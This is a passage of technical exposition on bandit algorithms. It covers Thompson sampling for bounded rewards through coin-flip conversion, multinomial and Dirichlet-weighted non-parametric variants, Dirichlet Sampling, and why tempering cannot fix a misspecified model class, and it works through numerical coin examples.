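Panda and Agrawal extend the theory to an algorithm that does not assume a particular shape for the reward distribution. Its index for an arm is the highest mean of any distribution in a broad class that is close enough, in KL divergence, to the arm's observed rewards. Such classes include rewards with known bounds and rewards with a known limit on a suitable moment. They prove that the tail of the number of plays of the second-best arm falls at least about as fast as 1/x. When rewards can take only a known finite set of values, they find the exact exponent, which is 1.32 for the original coins. The algorithm therefore has some margin above an exponent of 1 on these coins even without extra exploration, though the general guarantee does not provide any.

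### Turning rewards into coin flips

For rewards between 0 and 1, a Beta learner can replace each reward r with a simulated coin flip that has probability r of heads. Agrawal and Goyal used this method to extend their Bernoulli algorithm to all such rewards in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011).

The flips preserve each arm's mean, so if the rewards are independent, the Beta–Bernoulli model is now correct and its regret bounds apply. The learner doesn't need to assume a variance.

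The price is added noise. If the original reward has mean μ and variance V, the variance of the flip is

μ(1 − μ) = V + E[r(1 − r)].

The last term is zero for a real coin, whose rewards are already 0 or 1. It is largest for rewards that cluster around the middle of the range. Suppose arm E always pays 0.6 and arm F always pays 0.5. After conversion they look exactly like the original coins, so the learner plays F about 49 · ln T times. Someone who knew that the payments never vary could tell which arm pays more by playing each one once.

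The learner also has to know the range of the rewards to rescale them. If it allows for rewards of up to 10 when none exceeds 1, coins A and B look like coins with rates of 0.06 and 0.05. The optimal number of plays of B then rises from 49 · ln T to about 1,070 · ln T.

Rounding rewards to a finer grid adds less noise than rounding them to 0 or 1. Riou and Honda (2020), in *Bandit Algorithms Based on Thompson Sampling for Bounded Reward Distributions*, propose Multinomial Thompson sampling, which rounds each reward to one of the values 0, 1/M, 2/M, ..., 1. The learner keeps a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of these values. With M = 10, it rounds a reward of 0.63 up to 0.7 with probability 0.3 and down to 0.6 with probability 0.7, which preserves the mean. This adds a variance of at most 1/(4M²), or 0.0025, compared with up to 0.25 when rounding to 0 or 1. With M = 1, the algorithm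 is the ordinary Beta learner.

### Reweighting past rewards

Riou and Honda's other algorithm, Non-parametric Thompson sampling, needs no grid and no parametric likelihood. In every round, it scores each arm as follows.

1. Add an imaginary reward of 1, the highest possible, to the arm's list of n past rewards.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that add up to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely.
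3. Compute the weighted average of the list.

The learner plays the arm with the highest score. Suppose an arm has past rewards of 0.2 and 0.5, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the imaginary reward of 1 has a weight of 0.2. The arm's score is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.51.

The imaginary reward keeps the bootstrap learner from abandoning a coin for good after one tail, as it otherwise can. After k tails and no heads, the coin's score still exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/2^k, or about 1 in 1,000 after ten tails. For the Beta learner with a flat prior, the probability is half that.

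After h heads and t ≥ 1 tails, a coin's score has the distribution Beta(h + 1, t), which is almost the same as the ordinary posterior, Beta(h + 1, t + 1). *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums* (2023) shows that the algorithm fits the Bayesian form with a Dirichlet process as its prior, although Riou and Honda describe it as not strictly based on posterior sampling. A Dirichlet process is a prior over whole reward distributions instead of one or two parameters.

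Riou and Honda prove that the algorithm achieves the lowest possible long-run regret for independent rewards between 0 and 1. This minimum comes from an extension of the Lai–Robbins bound. An optimal learner plays each suboptimal arm i about ln T / K times, where K is the smallest KL divergence from the arm's real reward distribution to any distribution on [0, 1] with a mean above μ*.

Arm F always gives a reward of 0.5. Among reward distributions on [0, 1] with mean 0.6, the closest to F's gives 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.5. The divergence is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22, so the learner plays F about 4.5 · ln T times, compared with 49 · ln T after the coin-flip conversion. When all rewards are already 0 or 1, the conversion loses no information, so it makes no difference.

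The main drawback is computation. The learner has to store every distinct reward, and late in a million-round run it may draw almost a million weights for the best arm in a single round. The user must also know the upper limit on rewards.

#### Rewards without a known upper limit

*From Optimality to Robustness* (Baudry, Saux and Maillard, 2021) introduces Dirichlet Sampling to loosen these requirements. In each round, the arm with the most plays is the leader, and every arm with fewer plays is a challenger. The algorithm plays each challenger whose plain average or randomly reweighted average is at least as high as the leader's plain average. If no challenger qualifies, it plays the leader. It doesn't need to draw weights for the leader, which has the longest list of rewards. The extra reward in a challenger's list can depend on the data from both arms instead of being a fixed upper limit.

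Suppose coin A leads with an average of 0.6, and coin B has five heads in ten flips. If the extra reward is 1, B's reweighted average is at least 0.6 with probability 0.37.

Baudry and colleagues bound the plays of a worse arm by the number needed to tell it from the best arm, plus a constant and the cost of bad starts. The cost of bad starts depends on how often the best arm begins with low rewards and how long it then takes to win a challenge. This is the same balance that decides whether an assumed variance is safe. They give three versions of the algorithm:

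| Version | Rewards it covers | Long-run regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | bounded, possibly with an unknown upper limit | optimal |
| Quantile | possibly unbounded above, with a condition on the quantiles | logarithmic |
| Robust | any light-tailed rewards | slightly above logarithmic |

Ashutosh and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret for all light-tailed rewards. Baudry and colleagues achieve logarithmic regret by assuming conditions that exclude arms whose means depend on extremely rare, extremely large rewards. The Robust version drops these conditions, so its regret is slightly more than logarithmic.

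Baudry, Kaufmann and Maillard, in *Sub-sampling for Efficient Non-Parametric Bandit Exploration*, present a resampling method that is asymptotically optimal for Bernoulli, Gaussian and Poisson rewards without changing its settings. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) extends Non-parametric Thompson sampling to unbounded rewards, provided a suitable moment is bounded.

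### The two coins under each change

The table compares a Gaussian learner with the alternatives over a million rounds, using the earlier coins A and B, with rates of 0.6 and 0.5. It has a very wide prior and assumes σ² = 0.1. The middle column comes from the long-run formulas. The last column gives the average number of extra flips of B in runs where coin A starts with up to seven tails in a row, assuming the learner already knows B's rate. These figures are illustrative, not published results.

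| Learner | Typical flips of B | Average added by early tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 280 | 310 |
| The same, tempered with α = 0.4 | 690 | 8 |
| The same, tempered with α = 0.1 | 2,760 | 2 |
| Beta, flat prior | 680 | 6 |
| The same, tempered with α = 0.5 | 1,350 | 2 |
| Non-parametric | 680 | 2 |

The original learner looks best in typical runs. But runs that start with eight tails, or with a single head among many tails, add at least 300 flips to its average, bringing it to about 900 or more, compared with roughly 700 after tempering with α = 0.4. Bad starts matter here much sooner than you would expect from comparing T^0.31 with ln T, which ignores constants.

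Tempering with α = 0.1 gives the Gaussian learner a stronger proof and makes it more tolerant of streaks, but quadruples the typical number of flips compared with α = 0.4. The Beta and non-parametric learners do about as well as the best-tuned Gaussian learner without needing a value for σ². Their advantage grows when successes are rare, as with the coins with success rates of 0.02 and 0.01. A user with separate arms and bounded, independent rewards therefore has little reason to temper a Gaussian model instead of replacing it with one of these learners.

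### Why wider posteriors cannot repair a model class

Tempering multiplies every model's log-likelihood by the same number, so it does not change which model fits best. The posterior still settles on that model, but more slowly.

For example, the learner with a Laplace likelihood becomes nearly certain of the wrong value for arm D within 100 plays. With α = 0.1, it becomes just as certain of that wrong value after 1,000 plays.

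In the example with three drug doses, tempering does not help even temporarily. Widening the posterior produces steeper and more varied lines, but none of them peaks at the middle dose, so the learner keeps losing reward whenever that dose is best. When belief cycles between two wrong models, tempering slows the cycling but does not stop it.

Forced exploration would make the learner try the middle dose occasionally, but its model could not use the results to prefer that dose. A separate Beta belief about each dose would solve the problem, because separate beliefs can represent any combination of success rates. The learner would then have to test each dose on its own. This is practical with three doses, but with thousands of related actions the learner would lose the advantage of the linear model, which uses results from one action to learn about the others. A curve with one more parameter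 would fit all three doses exactly and still share information across a longer list, but it could fail in the same way if the pattern were more complicated.
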